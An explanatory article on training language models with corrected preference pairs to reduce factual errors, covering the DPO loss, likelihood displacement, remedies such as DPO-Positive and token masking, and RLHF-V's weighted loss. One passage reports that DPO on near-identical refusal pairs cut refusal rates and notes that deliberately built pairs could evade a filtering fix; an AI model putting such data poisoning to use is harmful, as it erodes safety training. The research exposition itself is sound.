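# Preference pairs made by correcting a model's own factual errors

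## What a corrected preference pair is

Large language models sometimes make false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. A model summarising a doctor's notes may add a symptom the patient never had, or a model describing a photograph may mention a dog that is not there. Preference training is one way to make hallucinations rarer. It uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Training adjusts the model so that the chosen response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

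In a corrected pair, the rejected response is text that the model wrote, and the chosen response is the same text with its factual errors corrected. The corrector is the person or other model that finds and rewrites the false parts. The edited span is the words that differ between the two versions. In theory, such a pair is useful because it penalises an error that the model actually makes and shows where in the text the error is.

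### The DPO loss

Earlier preference training took two stages. Researchers fitted a separate reward model to people's comparisons of responses, then used reinforcement learning to push the language model toward high rewards, with a penalty for straying from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a single loss on the pairs has the same optimum, given a standard model of how people choose between two options. Most experiments with corrected pairs use this loss, DPO for short, or a variant of it:

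$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

where $\Delta(y)$ is the shift that training has produced in the log probability of a response $y$:

$$\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the chosen response (the winner), $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser), and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over all the pairs. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with adjustable weights $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability it gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, usually of the policy before DPO began. The shift is positive if the policy gives the response a higher probability than the reference model does, and negative if lower. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective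 keeps the policy close to the reference model. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

At the first step the policy and the reference model are identical, so both shifts are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.63 with $\beta = 0.1$. It would fall by the same amount if the chosen response's probability stayed the same and the rejected one's dropped to a quarter of its initial value, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two shifts. The chosen response can become less likely while the gap grows, which is called likelihood displacement.

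The two responses in the formula can come from any source. Rafailov and colleagues describe drawing both from the reference model and asking people which is better. For factual errors, researchers have settled on three ways to construct the pair.

### Three pairs from one biography

Take the prompt "Write a short biography of Mary Wollstonecraft", and suppose that the model answers:

> Mary Wollstonecraft was born in London in 1759. She published A Vindication of the Rights of Woman in 1796. She died in 1797, days after giving birth to her second daughter.

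The book came out in 1792. Everything else is true.

| Construction | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled-and-verified | Mary Wollstonecraft was an English writer and philosopher. Her best-known book, A Vindication of the Rights of Woman, appeared in 1792. She married William Godwin in 1797. | The model's answer above, with 1796 |
| Injected-error | Mary Wollstonecraft, born in Spitalfields in 1759, was a writer and teacher. A Vindication of the Rights of Woman came out in 1792. She died in 1797. | The same text, with "Dublin" in place of "Spitalfields" |
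| Corrected | The model's answer above, with 1792 in place of 1796 | The model's answer above, with 1796 |

In a sampled-and-verified pair, the model wrote both responses, and a fact-check of their claims decides which one is preferred. The prompt about Wollstonecraft comes from an experiment of this kind in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* by Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023). They sampled ten short biographies of each person from the model, had GPT-3.5 split each biography into single claims, and had a smaller model check each claim against Wikipedia. A biography's score was the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported. Any two biographies of the same person with different scores formed a pair, so one person could yield up to 45 pairs.

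A checker might find seven claims in the example answer, six of them true. The other sample in the table has no false claims, so it is preferred. But the two texts also differ in their opening, their phrasing and the events they mention, and nothing in the pair identifies the date as the reason for the preference. The preferred sample can also contain false claims. A sample with nine true claims out of ten would beat one with six out of seven, and DPO would then train the model towards the one false claim along with the true ones.

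This construction remains common. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used it as a baseline for online reinforcement learning, where the model keeps generating and scoring new responses during training. Factual precision was nearly equal (67.8% for DPO, 68.1% online), but the DPO model's answers were far less helpful. Developers also rank sampled responses for general quality, with correctness as only one criterion. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling four responses per prompt and pairing the best with the worst. For most of the data, a judge model scored each response from 1 to 10.

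Injected-error pairs are made the opposite way, by adding errors to a text that is already trustworthy. *Synthetic Imitation Edit Feedback for Factual Alignment in Clinical Summarization* (2023) used ChatGPT to add false facts to reference summaries of clinical notes. The reference summary became the chosen response and the altered one the rejected response. No one has to search for the errors, because the program that inserts them can also record where they are. The drawback is that the pair leaves out the model's own errors. In the table's example, the model never wrote "Dublin", and its actual mistake about the book doesn't appear in the pair. The method is still in use. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite correct answers with two or three subtle errors, then mixed the results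 with existing preference data to make 45,000 pairs for F-DPO, a variant of DPO.

The corrected pair consists of the model's answer and the same answer with one date changed. The checker has more to do than in the other constructions, because they must find the error and also supply the correct fact. Fact-checking alone is slow, and Tian and colleagues cite an estimate that a professional takes about nine minutes to check one biography.

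In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) sort the work on image description into the same three groups and find a fault in each. Injected errors do not come from the model, two sampled responses may both contain hallucinations, and they argue that the model would hardly ever produce the corrected responses.

### A real error, but whose correction?

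The argument for using realistic errors is that DPO lowers the probability of the rejected response relative to the chosen one. If the model was never likely to say that Wollstonecraft was born in Dublin, training against that answer gains little. But the model did write 1796, so training against that date targets an error that readers would otherwise see.

The chosen half, however, includes new words from the corrector that the model might never have written. In reinforcement learning, on-policy text is, strictly speaking, text sampled from the current policy. Work on DPO often uses a looser definition, in which a response is on-policy if the model would produce it with reasonable probability and off-policy if it would almost never do so. Yang and colleagues write the on-policy condition as $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) > \epsilon$ for some small threshold $\epsilon$. The objective behind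 DPO penalises distance from the reference model, so moving toward a response that the reference model almost never gives incurs a large penalty.

Any long response has a tiny probability, because the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words) multiply. *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (Lim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares average log probabilities per token. The image model it studies assigned a much lower average to GPT-4V's corrections than to the model's original descriptions. The model's own corrections had about the same average as the originals. Both GPT-4V and the model also added new detail when correcting, so the gap does not measure the effect of correction alone.

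How far a correction strays from what the model would write depends on the corrector. If the corrector replaces "1796" with "1792", the model may have nearly chosen that date anyway. It probably would not have written a new sentence about the pamphlet war over the French Revolution in the corrector's own style. Even a single date can be off-policy if the model has no inkling of it. *FLAME* (2024) reports a pilot study suggesting that off-policy text can do harm. The chosen responses were biographies that a model had written with the help of retrieved documents, and the rejected ones were the same model's unaided biographies. The chosen biographies were more accurate, but DPO on these pairs made the model hallucinate more than it had before DPO. DPO on the model's own samples, ranked for factuality, made it more accurate. Because the chosen biographies were whole new texts, the study suggests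 a risk for corrected pairs but did not test them.

### A marked error, but does the loss use the mark?

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) make the clearest case for localization in *RLHF-V*, where people corrected a model's descriptions of images. They write the difference between a chosen and a rejected response as a sum, $Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$. The term $Y_p$ is the behaviour people prefer, such as stating the right date. $Y_s$ is superficial bias, such as favouring certain words, which a model can learn to exploit. $Y_n$ is the ordinary variation in how people say the same thing. The difference between two independent samples mixes all three, so training needs many pairs to pick out the preferred behaviour. When a correction changes only the false words, the difference is almost entirely $Y_p$. The correction also supplies the right answer, which a ranking of two flawed responses does not.

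The difficulty is that DPO receives no list of edited words. It receives two complete responses, and the log probability of each is a sum over all its tokens:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

where $y_i$ is the $i$-th token and $y_{<i}$ is everything before it. The token for the date enters this sum on the same terms as the token for "She". Yu and colleagues raise this objection to plain DPO themselves, and their remedy is to give the corrected segments extra weight. *EAVer* (2026), on a model that checks facts by searching for evidence, goes further. Each of its 794 pairs sets the model's own record of a check against the same record with only the wrong verdict changed. Identical tokens, it argues, cancel when the loss compares the two. Its training method still masks out every unchanged position, so that only the verdict tokens count.

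### Measuring the size of an edit

Both attractions assume a minimal correction, which changes what is false and leaves the rest alone. In a free rewrite, the corrector starts from the same response but can also rephrase, reorder and add. The rejected response is still the model's own, but the two responses no longer differ only in the corrected facts, and the chosen one contains more of the corrector's language.

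A common measure is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Researchers count it in characters or in tokens. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, a system that looks up evidence and edits a model's text to agree with it, turned the distance into a score for how much of the original $x$ survives in the revision $y$:

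$$\text{Pres}(x,y) = \max\left(1 - \frac{\text{Lev}(x,y)}{\text{length}(x)},\ 0\right)$$

The Wollstonecraft answer has 173 characters and its correction changes one of them, so the score is 0.994. Gao and colleagues also used the distance to reject any single edit of more than 50 characters or more than half the length of the original text. They measured preservation as well as accuracy because an editor could score perfectly on agreement with the evidence by pasting in a retrieved document.

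Word overlap, or Jaccard similarity, is a cruder measure. It divides the number of distinct words two texts share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The texts in the corrected pair about Wollstonecraft share 25 of 27 words, a similarity of 0.93. Those in the sampled pair share 13 of 38, or 0.34.

A model told to revise an answer minimally may still change a lot. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-turbo minimally revise a smaller model's answers for clarity, correctness and engagement. Word overlap between answer and revision averaged 43%, against 39% for two independent samples from the smaller model, and edit distance averaged 1,108 characters, against 1,258. By these measures, the revisions resembled fresh answers much more than corrections that change a single date, which is unsurprising given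 how much the reviser had to improve.

Newer models still edit more than they need to, at least in code. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted small bugs in working programs, so they knew the smallest repair in advance. They then measured how far each model's repair went beyond it. In one case, GPT-5.4 inserted 60 lines when a one-line change would have fixed the bug. Asking models to keep as much of the original code as possible cut the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131, on a scale where 1 would mean a complete rewrite. The smallest repair is seldom known for factual corrections, so edit distance alone doesn't show which changes were necessary.

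Some methods do more than correct errors. Lim and colleagues' method first removes or replaces the false parts of an image description, then adds missing visual details to keep the chosen response from becoming too bare.

### Replacing a false claim or deleting it

Even a minimal corrector must choose between replacing 1796 with 1792 and deleting "in 1796", which leaves a true sentence with no date. Deletion counts as the larger edit because it removes eight characters and replacement changes only one, even though the shortened sentence asserts less. Replacement trains the model to favour the right date, while deletion trains it to favour leaving the date out.

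In *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2024) use the model's own knowledge to decide whether to correct a claim or delete it. When their evaluator, FenCE, finds a claim false or unverifiable, they ask the model that wrote it whether the claim is factual, without showing it any documents. They have the claim deleted if the model answers "unknown" and corrected if it answers "true" or "false". They worry that training a model to state facts it barely absorbed will make it worse at distinguishing what it remembers from what merely sounds plausible. The test is rough, since a model that confidently repeats 1796 passes without having shown any knowledge of 1792. In *EVER*, Kang, Ni and Yao (2023) decide by the evidence instead. They revise a detail that the evidence contradicts, and rewrite the whole sentence when the evidence neither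 supports nor refutes it.

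## What preference training learns from two nearly identical responses

A minimal correction leaves most of a response unchanged. In DPO's token-by-token loss, the shared words before the correction cancel out, but those after it still affect the loss. Even at the correction itself, the model may learn something other than the right answer.

### Before, at and after the edit

The policy enters the DPO loss only through the difference between the log probabilities of the two responses. Suppose that the responses are equally long and differ in a single token, at position $m$, where the chosen one has $a$ and the rejected one has $b$. In the corrected pair about Mary Wollstonecraft, $a$ is "1792" and $b$ is "1796", if each year counts as one token. Let $c$ stand for the prompt and the shared opening. The difference is then:

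$$\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) = \underbrace{0}_{\text{before}} + \underbrace{\log p(a \mid c) - \log p(b \mid c)}_{\text{at the edit}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i>m} \big[\log p(y_i \mid x, y_{w,<i}) - \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{l,<i})\big]}_{\text{after}}$$

The two responses are identical up to the first edited token, so the log probabilities of the tokens before it cancel exactly, and so do their gradients. Training can still change the model's predictions of those tokens indirectly, because every prediction uses the same weights.

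At the edit, the model computes a score, or logit, $z_k$ for each token $k$ in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(k \mid c) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The denominator is the same for $a$ and $b$, so it cancels, and $\log p(a \mid c) - \log p(b \mid c) = z_a - z_b$. The gradient of this difference is +1 on the logit of the corrected token, −1 on the logit of the original token and 0 on all the others. DPO multiplies this gradient by a factor that starts at $\beta/2$ and shrinks as the gap between the responses grows, without changing its direction.

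The result holds for the first changed token of any edit. If the corrector deletes "in 1796", the first change is a full stop where the original had "in", so training favours ending the sentence there. In a longer edit, the later changed tokens follow different text in the two responses, so the +1 and −1 no longer apply to them.

After the edit, both biographies say she died in 1797, but in one this follows "1792" and in the other "1796". The model may give the same words a different probability in each case, so these terms don't cancel. *EAVer*'s argument that identical tokens cancel is therefore exact only for tokens before the first edit.

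### Where the freed probability goes

Suppose that, at the date, the model gives "1796" a probability of 0.60, "1792" a probability of 0.02, and all other tokens the remaining 0.38. Moving the two logits one unit each in the direction of the gradient shrinks the weight of "1796" from 0.60 to $0.60 \times e^{-1} \approx 0.22$ and raises that of "1792" from 0.02 to $0.02 \times e \approx 0.05$. The rest stay at 0.38. Dividing each weight by the new total gives the second row of this table, and larger moves give the rows below it.

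| Move of each logit | Original ("1796") | Corrected ("1792") | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| 1 unit | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| 2 units | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| 3 units | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.47 |

In the first step, the probability of "1796" falls by 0.26, and about three quarters of that goes to answers that are neither "1796" nor the correction. One of them might be 1790, when Wollstonecraft's earlier *A Vindication of the Rights of Men* appeared. Some of these continuations could be true, such as "in London", but every other date is false, so the model has also become more likely to make a new mistake.

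The loss has no term for this. It depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, which has improved from 1:30 to about 1:4. The ratio would be the same if "1792" had stayed at 0.02 while "1796" fell to 0.08 and everything else rose to 0.90. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) makes the general point that two policies can improve equally on the objective while redistributing probability very differently.

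The corrected token does catch up when the moves are larger. Whether training makes moves that large depends on the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the other pairs.

In an injected-error pair, the probabilities are reversed. If the true token starts at 0.60 and the inserted error at 0.02, the same one-unit step raises the true token to 0.81 and cuts the total for all other answers from 0.38 to 0.19. The probabilities at the edited token therefore change more favourably when the correct response is already likely, although the penalised error had almost no probability to lose.

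### When the correct answer becomes less likely

In the table, "1792" gains at every step. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) proves that this must happen for one-token responses if training leaves the model's hidden embedding fixed. The hidden embedding $h$ is the list of numbers that the network computes from the text so far. Each token $k$ has its own vector $W_k$, and the token's logit is the inner product of $W_k$ and $h$.

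Normal training also changes $h$, moving it in the direction $W_a - W_b$. This changes the logit of any token $k$ in proportion to $\langle W_k, W_a - W_b \rangle$. For the corrected token this equals $\|W_a\|^2 - \langle W_a, W_b \rangle$, which is small when the two tokens have similar vectors. A third token's logit can then rise more than the corrected token's and reduce its probability. Two years from the same decade plausibly have similar vectors, so corrections of dates may be especially prone to this.

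Razin and colleagues named likelihood displacement. They call it benign if the lost probability goes to responses about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. Where the response gives a date, only one answer is right, so the displacement can rarely be benign.

Their simplest experiment used prompts that contain a statement, which the model answers with one word to say whether it agrees. They trained three models with DPO, each time on a single prompt, and averaged the largest fall in the preferred word's probability over ten runs. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No", "Never" and "Maybe" were among the words that became more likely. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" became more likely. Pairs with opposite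 meanings also caused large falls, but the words that became more likely were often variants of the preferred word, such as "yes" without the capital.

### The words after the edit

In *Smaug* (2024), Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues had already linked the problem to small edits. According to Razin and colleagues, *Smaug* showed in controlled settings that pairs with a small edit distance can lead to displacement. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the symptom observed in *Smaug* as a drop in accuracy.

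This happens because of the text that both responses share after the correction. Suppose the model gives one token of that text a probability of 0.9 in the chosen response and 0.8 in the rejected one. Making the token more likely in the chosen response pushes its logit up by $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$, and making it less likely in the rejected response pushes its logit down by $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$. If the two contexts are so similar that the network can hardly change one prediction without changing the other, the net push is 0.1 downward, even though the token was not part of the error.

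Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) prove this in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* for two responses that differ in one token. Following Pal and colleagues, they assume that the shared ending is more probable after the chosen text than after the rejected text. After one step of DPO, the chosen response's tokens before the edit keep their probability, the edited token becomes more probable, and the tokens after it become less probable. A longer ending makes the total drop in probability larger.

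To test this, they trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets, with the correct label as the chosen response and the opposite label as the rejected one. The chosen response became more likely when it was a single word, "Positive" or "Negative". It became less likely when the word "sentiment" followed the label, and its probability fell further with the longer ending "sentiment based on my judgement". They also found that the gradients for the two opposite labels pointed in opposing directions, while those for the shared tokens were nearly parallel.

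The theory did not fit perfectly. Yuan and colleagues derive a condition under which the chosen response should lose probability:

$$\langle \nabla \log \pi_w, \nabla \log \pi_l \rangle > \|\nabla \log \pi_w\|^2$$

Here $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. For $\pi_w$ to fall, the inner product of the two responses' gradients must exceed the squared norm of the chosen response's gradient. In the GPT-2 runs with endings, $\pi_w$ fell even though this condition was not met. The researchers suggest this may be because the formula is only a first-order approximation.

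The assumption about the ending also fits some pairs better than others. In a maths solution, a wrong number in the middle makes the correct continuation less likely, as Pal and colleagues assume. But in a corrected pair, the model wrote the ending after its own error, so the ending may be more likely after the error than after the correction. The net effect of training is then to make the shared ending more likely. Corrected pairs probably include both kinds, so the theorem alone can't predict whether the probability of their chosen responses will fall.

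### Similar to a reader, similar to the model

Razin and colleagues argue that what matters is similarity inside the model and not on the page. They measure it with a score called CHES, for centered hidden embedding similarity:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle S_w, S_l \rangle - \|S_w\|^2$$

where $S_w$ and $S_l$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings over the tokens of the chosen and the rejected response. They ranked the pairs of a standard preference dataset, UltraFeedback, by this score, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, and trained a model on each subset with DPO. The higher the score, the more the chosen responses lost. When they ranked the pairs by edit distance, no such pattern appeared, and at nearly every distance the chosen responses became more likely on average.

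This qualifies the claim about small edits, but it is weak evidence that corrected pairs are safe. UltraFeedback consists of separately written answers, so even its closest pairs may differ by far more than one date. The CHES score also gives reason for concern. If $S_w$ and $S_l$ have the same norm, CHES cannot exceed zero, and two nearly identical responses score close to that maximum. CHES can exceed zero when the rejected response is much longer than the chosen one, which Razin and colleagues often found in their high-scoring pairs.

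Displacement can do damage when the two responses in a pair are similar. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two models to refuse unsafe requests, with pairs made from each model's own responses. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate instead. This filter is of little use to someone who makes near-identical pairs on purpose, because it would discard them.

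Later work has treated displacement as an established fact about DPO. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven papers that report it. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) tracked the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses while training a small Qwen model. It fell steadily under DPO, so responses outside the pairs must have gained probability. According to *Gradient-Gated DPO*, some of that probability concentrates on outputs the model is already confident in. For a factual question, such an output could easily be another popular misconception.

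*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also links displacement to pairs of similar responses, but suggests that these pairs may still contain useful local information, even where a loss based on the gap between responses is the wrong way to extract it. Most of the proposed remedies keep the pairs and change the loss.

### Adding a likelihood term

The most direct remedy is to add the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen response:

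$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the new term. At the edited token, this term pushes the corrected token's logit up by $1 - p(a \mid c)$ and every other token's logit down by that token's own probability, all scaled by $\alpha$. In the example, a third date with a probability of 0.20 would get a push of −0.20, where DPO alone gives it none. The new term also reaches its minimum only when the corrected token has all the probability, so a better ratio is no longer enough. In the refusal experiment, adding such a term prevented the drop, although filtering the data raised refusals more.

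Choosing $\alpha$ is difficult because DPO's gradient shrinks as the gap grows, while the likelihood term keeps its full weight. Cho and colleagues calculate that with common settings ($\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$) the likelihood term has at least ten times DPO's influence on the chosen response. In their run, it drove the probability of the chosen responses toward 100% and moved the model far from the reference model. With corrected pairs, the term also trains the model to reproduce the whole chosen response, including any errors that the corrector missed.

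In *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024) present RISE, a method that creates preference pairs by adding errors rather than correcting them. The model inserts small errors into a correct maths solution it wrote, such as a miscalculation or a missing term, changing about ten tokens per step. The correct step is the chosen response and the damaged step is the rejected one. Xu and colleagues warn that training on such similar pairs can easily make the correct solutions less likely, so they add a likelihood term whenever a chosen text becomes less probable than it was under the reference model.

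They trained on these pairs and on ordinary pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. Qwen2-7B-Instruct improved from 52.2% to 59.9% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 85.4% to 88.4% on the easier GSM8K. So training on near-identical pairs can work well with this safeguard, at least when the model wrote the correct half. These gains don't show how much the safeguard contributed.

### Anchoring to the reference model

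An anchor limits how far a probability may move from its starting point. DPO-Positive, the loss that Pal and colleagues proposed in response to the problem, subtracts a penalty when the chosen response falls below its probability under the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO-Positive}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l) - \lambda \max(0, -\Delta(y_w))]\big)\Big]$$

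The constant $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose that training lowers the log probability of the chosen response by 1 and that of the rejected response by 3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.60. With $\lambda = 5$, the DPO-Positive loss rises to 0.85, which discourages this change. Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on preferences between summaries and found that DPO lowered the probability of both responses, while DPO-Positive raised the probability of the chosen ones.

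The penalty doesn't stop third answers from gaining probability. In the first step of the example, "1792" rises from 0.02 to 0.08. If the probability of the rest of the response doesn't change, the penalty stays at zero and the other tokens still gain the extra 0.20. Cho and colleagues found something similar in a toy problem with four possible responses to each prompt. DPO-Positive stopped the chosen response's probability from falling but hardly raised it in some cases, and responses outside the pair gained probability.

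The penalty also applies to the response as a whole. Raising the probability of "1792" from 0.02 to 0.08 adds about 1.4 to the log probability of the response, so each of twenty later tokens could lose about 7% of its probability before the total fell below its starting value and the penalty switched on.

Cho and colleagues propose a loss that replaces the policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's probabilities, in equal parts in their main experiments. Even if the policy's probability falls to zero, the mixture only halves, so suppressing the rejected response can add no more than $\log 2$ to the gap. After that, the loss can fall only if the chosen response becomes more likely. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with this loss scored 74.3 on IFEval, a test of following instructions, compared with 72.7 for DPO, 72.5 for DPO-Positive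 and 73.5 for DPO with a likelihood term. These differences are small and come from single runs, and the training pairs were general preferences rather than corrections.

Other anchors include *ACPO* (2026), which proposes asymmetric constraints for models that process images, and APO, from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, which specifies whether each response should become more or less likely. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) does target responses outside the pair, by penalising the answer that the reference model produces when it always takes the most probable token. In the Wollstonecraft example, though, that answer contains "1796", so the method would penalise the original error again, not "1790".

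### Giving the edited tokens more weight

The remaining option is to reduce the influence of the shared ending. *RLHF-V* does this with a weighted loss called DDPO, and *EAVer* does it with a mask. SALT, a loss for edited clinical summaries, also treats changed and unchanged tokens differently. Yuan and colleagues suggest learning a mask during training, with a penalty that keeps the number of selected tokens small. This could help when nobody has marked the edits, or when a rewrite has changed many words that don't matter.

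Masking the shared ending removes the loss's direct effect on it, but the gradient at the edited token is still +1 for the correct token, −1 for the wrong one and 0 for all others. A larger weight only moves the model along the rows of the table faster. To make other wrong answers less likely, the loss on the edited tokens also needs a likelihood term.

*Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses only the likelihood term. It trains a model to follow instructions about its written reasoning, such as to reason in Chinese or without commas. A script or GPT-5 finds the first place where the reasoning breaks the instruction and replaces fewer than two tokens on average. The model then continues from the corrected text, and the process repeats until the reasoning complies. Because the model rewrites everything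 after each correction, no old text remains that could conflict with it. Training raises the likelihood of only the replacement tokens. At other tokens, a penalty keeps the trained model's predictions close to the original model's.

Qwen3-32B followed the instructions in 13% of cases before training. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the edited texts raised this to 40.3%, and training only on their edited tokens raised it to 87%. When the researchers collected fresh edits as the model improved, compliance reached 97%. Training only on edited tokens slightly reduced accuracy on a set of olympiad problems, from 61% to 57% with the fixed edits and to 59% with the fresh ones, while ordinary fine-tuning left it at 61%. Without the anchor, most of the gain in compliance remained, but results varied more between runs and carried over less well to new instructions.

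This is strong evidence that a loss can make good use of an edit's location. Yakovleva and colleagues wrote out a DPO version but left testing it to future work. Facts may also be harder to teach this way than instructions, because every example of reasoning in Chinese reinforces the same habit, while correcting the date of Wollstonecraft's book doesn't teach the model when anyone else's book came out.

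## RLHF-V: human corrections of image descriptions

The weighted loss DDPO comes from RLHF-V, a 2023 experiment in which Yu and colleagues had people correct an image model's mistakes. The model, Muffin, joins an image encoder to Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter language model. Annotators corrected about 1,400 of Muffin's responses, and training on the resulting pairs took less than an hour on eight GPUs. According to the paper's abstract, the hallucination rate fell by 34.8%. That figure is correct, but it covers only errors about objects, and the corrections were only one part of the training.

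### What the annotators changed

Some of the prompts came from an existing instruction dataset, and GPT-4 wrote others that asked for a description of an image. Muffin generated the responses, and the annotators rewrote the parts that didn't match the image. The responses averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments, or about one correction every 24 words. Objects made up 41.2% of the corrections, positions 20.3%, numbers 16.5%, attributes such as colour 10.0%, actions 5.3% and other types 6.8%.

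These pairs are messier than the Wollstonecraft example, where only a date changes. Each response has two or three corrections, and the shared text between corrections doesn't cancel in the DPO loss.

Yu and colleagues asked for corrections instead of rankings for two reasons. First, rankings are hard to give. If one description has the wrong number of people and another includes a clock that isn't there, annotators often can't agree on which is better overall, but they can usually say what is false in each. Second, Yu and colleagues claim that a correction separates the preferred behaviour from superficial bias and ordinary variation in wording.

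A later experiment casts doubt on the part about bias. Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, trained reward models to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. A reward model trained on RLHF-V's pairs identified the chosen response in 86% of unseen pairs from the same dataset, but in only 12% of pairs from POVID, a dataset in which GPT-4V injected errors into trusted answers. A reward model trained on POVID was right on only 24% of RLHF-V's pairs. Both cross-dataset results are far below the 50% expected from guessing.

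The edited text is the chosen response in RLHF-V and the rejected one in POVID. The reward models did well on RLHF-V and failed on POVID, as they would if they had learned to prefer edited text. Amirloo and colleagues suggest that the models learned to recognise the unedited response. If so, corrections remove the differences in style between two independent samples but introduce a new superficial cue, the traces of editing. The data evidently contain this cue, but the experiment doesn't show that a model trained with DPO learns it.

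### The DDPO formula

DDPO, for dense direct preference optimization, replaces DPO's sum of token log probabilities with a weighted average:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{y_i \in y_u} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{y_i \in y_c} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\Big], \qquad N = |y_u| + \gamma\,|y_c|$$

Here $x$ includes the image as well as the prompt. The set $y_u$ contains the unchanged tokens, and $y_c$ contains the tokens in corrected segments, which are the annotator's corrections in the chosen response and Muffin's errors in the rejected one. The weight $\gamma$ was 5 in the experiment, so a corrected token counts five times as much as an unchanged one. The rest of the DPO loss stays the same, with $\beta = 0.5$.

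If a rejected response has 80 tokens, 8 of them in corrected segments, the normalizing factor is $N = 72 + 5 \times 8 = 112$. The corrected tokens then have 40/112 of the total weight, or 36%, compared with 10% if all tokens were weighted equally.

The purpose of $N$, the total weight, is to stop longer responses from getting higher scores. In a plain sum, a longer response has more terms through which training can widen the gap. Dividing by $N$ removes that advantage, but it also means that the shared opening of the two responses, which cancels exactly in DPO, cancels in DDPO only if $N$ is the same for both. If the annotator deletes three of the eight false tokens and replaces the other five one for one, $N$ is 97 for the chosen response and 112 for the rejected one. Each token of the shared opening then gets a small upward push, about a thirtieth as strong as the downward push on a false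 token. This effect is minor, but it means that the loss doesn't act only on the corrections.

### Where the improvement came from

Before using any corrections, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Muffin on VQAv2, a large set of questions about images with short answers written by people. They did this because they suspected that Muffin had picked up some of its hallucinations from instruction data written by other language models. They also stopped randomly cropping the training images, since a crop can remove an object that the text mentions. They then trained Muffin with DDPO for seven passes over the corrected pairs.

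The main RLHF-V test used 146 prompts, made up of 50 requests for image descriptions from Object HalBench and 96 open questions about images from MMHal-Bench. People read each response and marked its errors by type. The table shows the number of responses with at least one error of each type, calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Any error | Object | Position | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
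| Muffin | 109 (74.7%) | 49 (33.6%) | 24 (16.4%) | 38 (26.0%) |
| Fine-tuned on VQAv2 only | 95 (65.1%) | 50 (34.3%) | 25 (17.1%) | 25 (17.1%) |
| VQAv2, then plain DPO on the corrections | 84 (57.5%) | 32 (21.9%) | 17 (11.6%) | 17 (11.6%) |
| VQAv2, then DDPO on the corrections (RLHF-V) | 81 (55.5%) | 32 (21.9%) | 11 (7.5%) | 21 (14.4%) |

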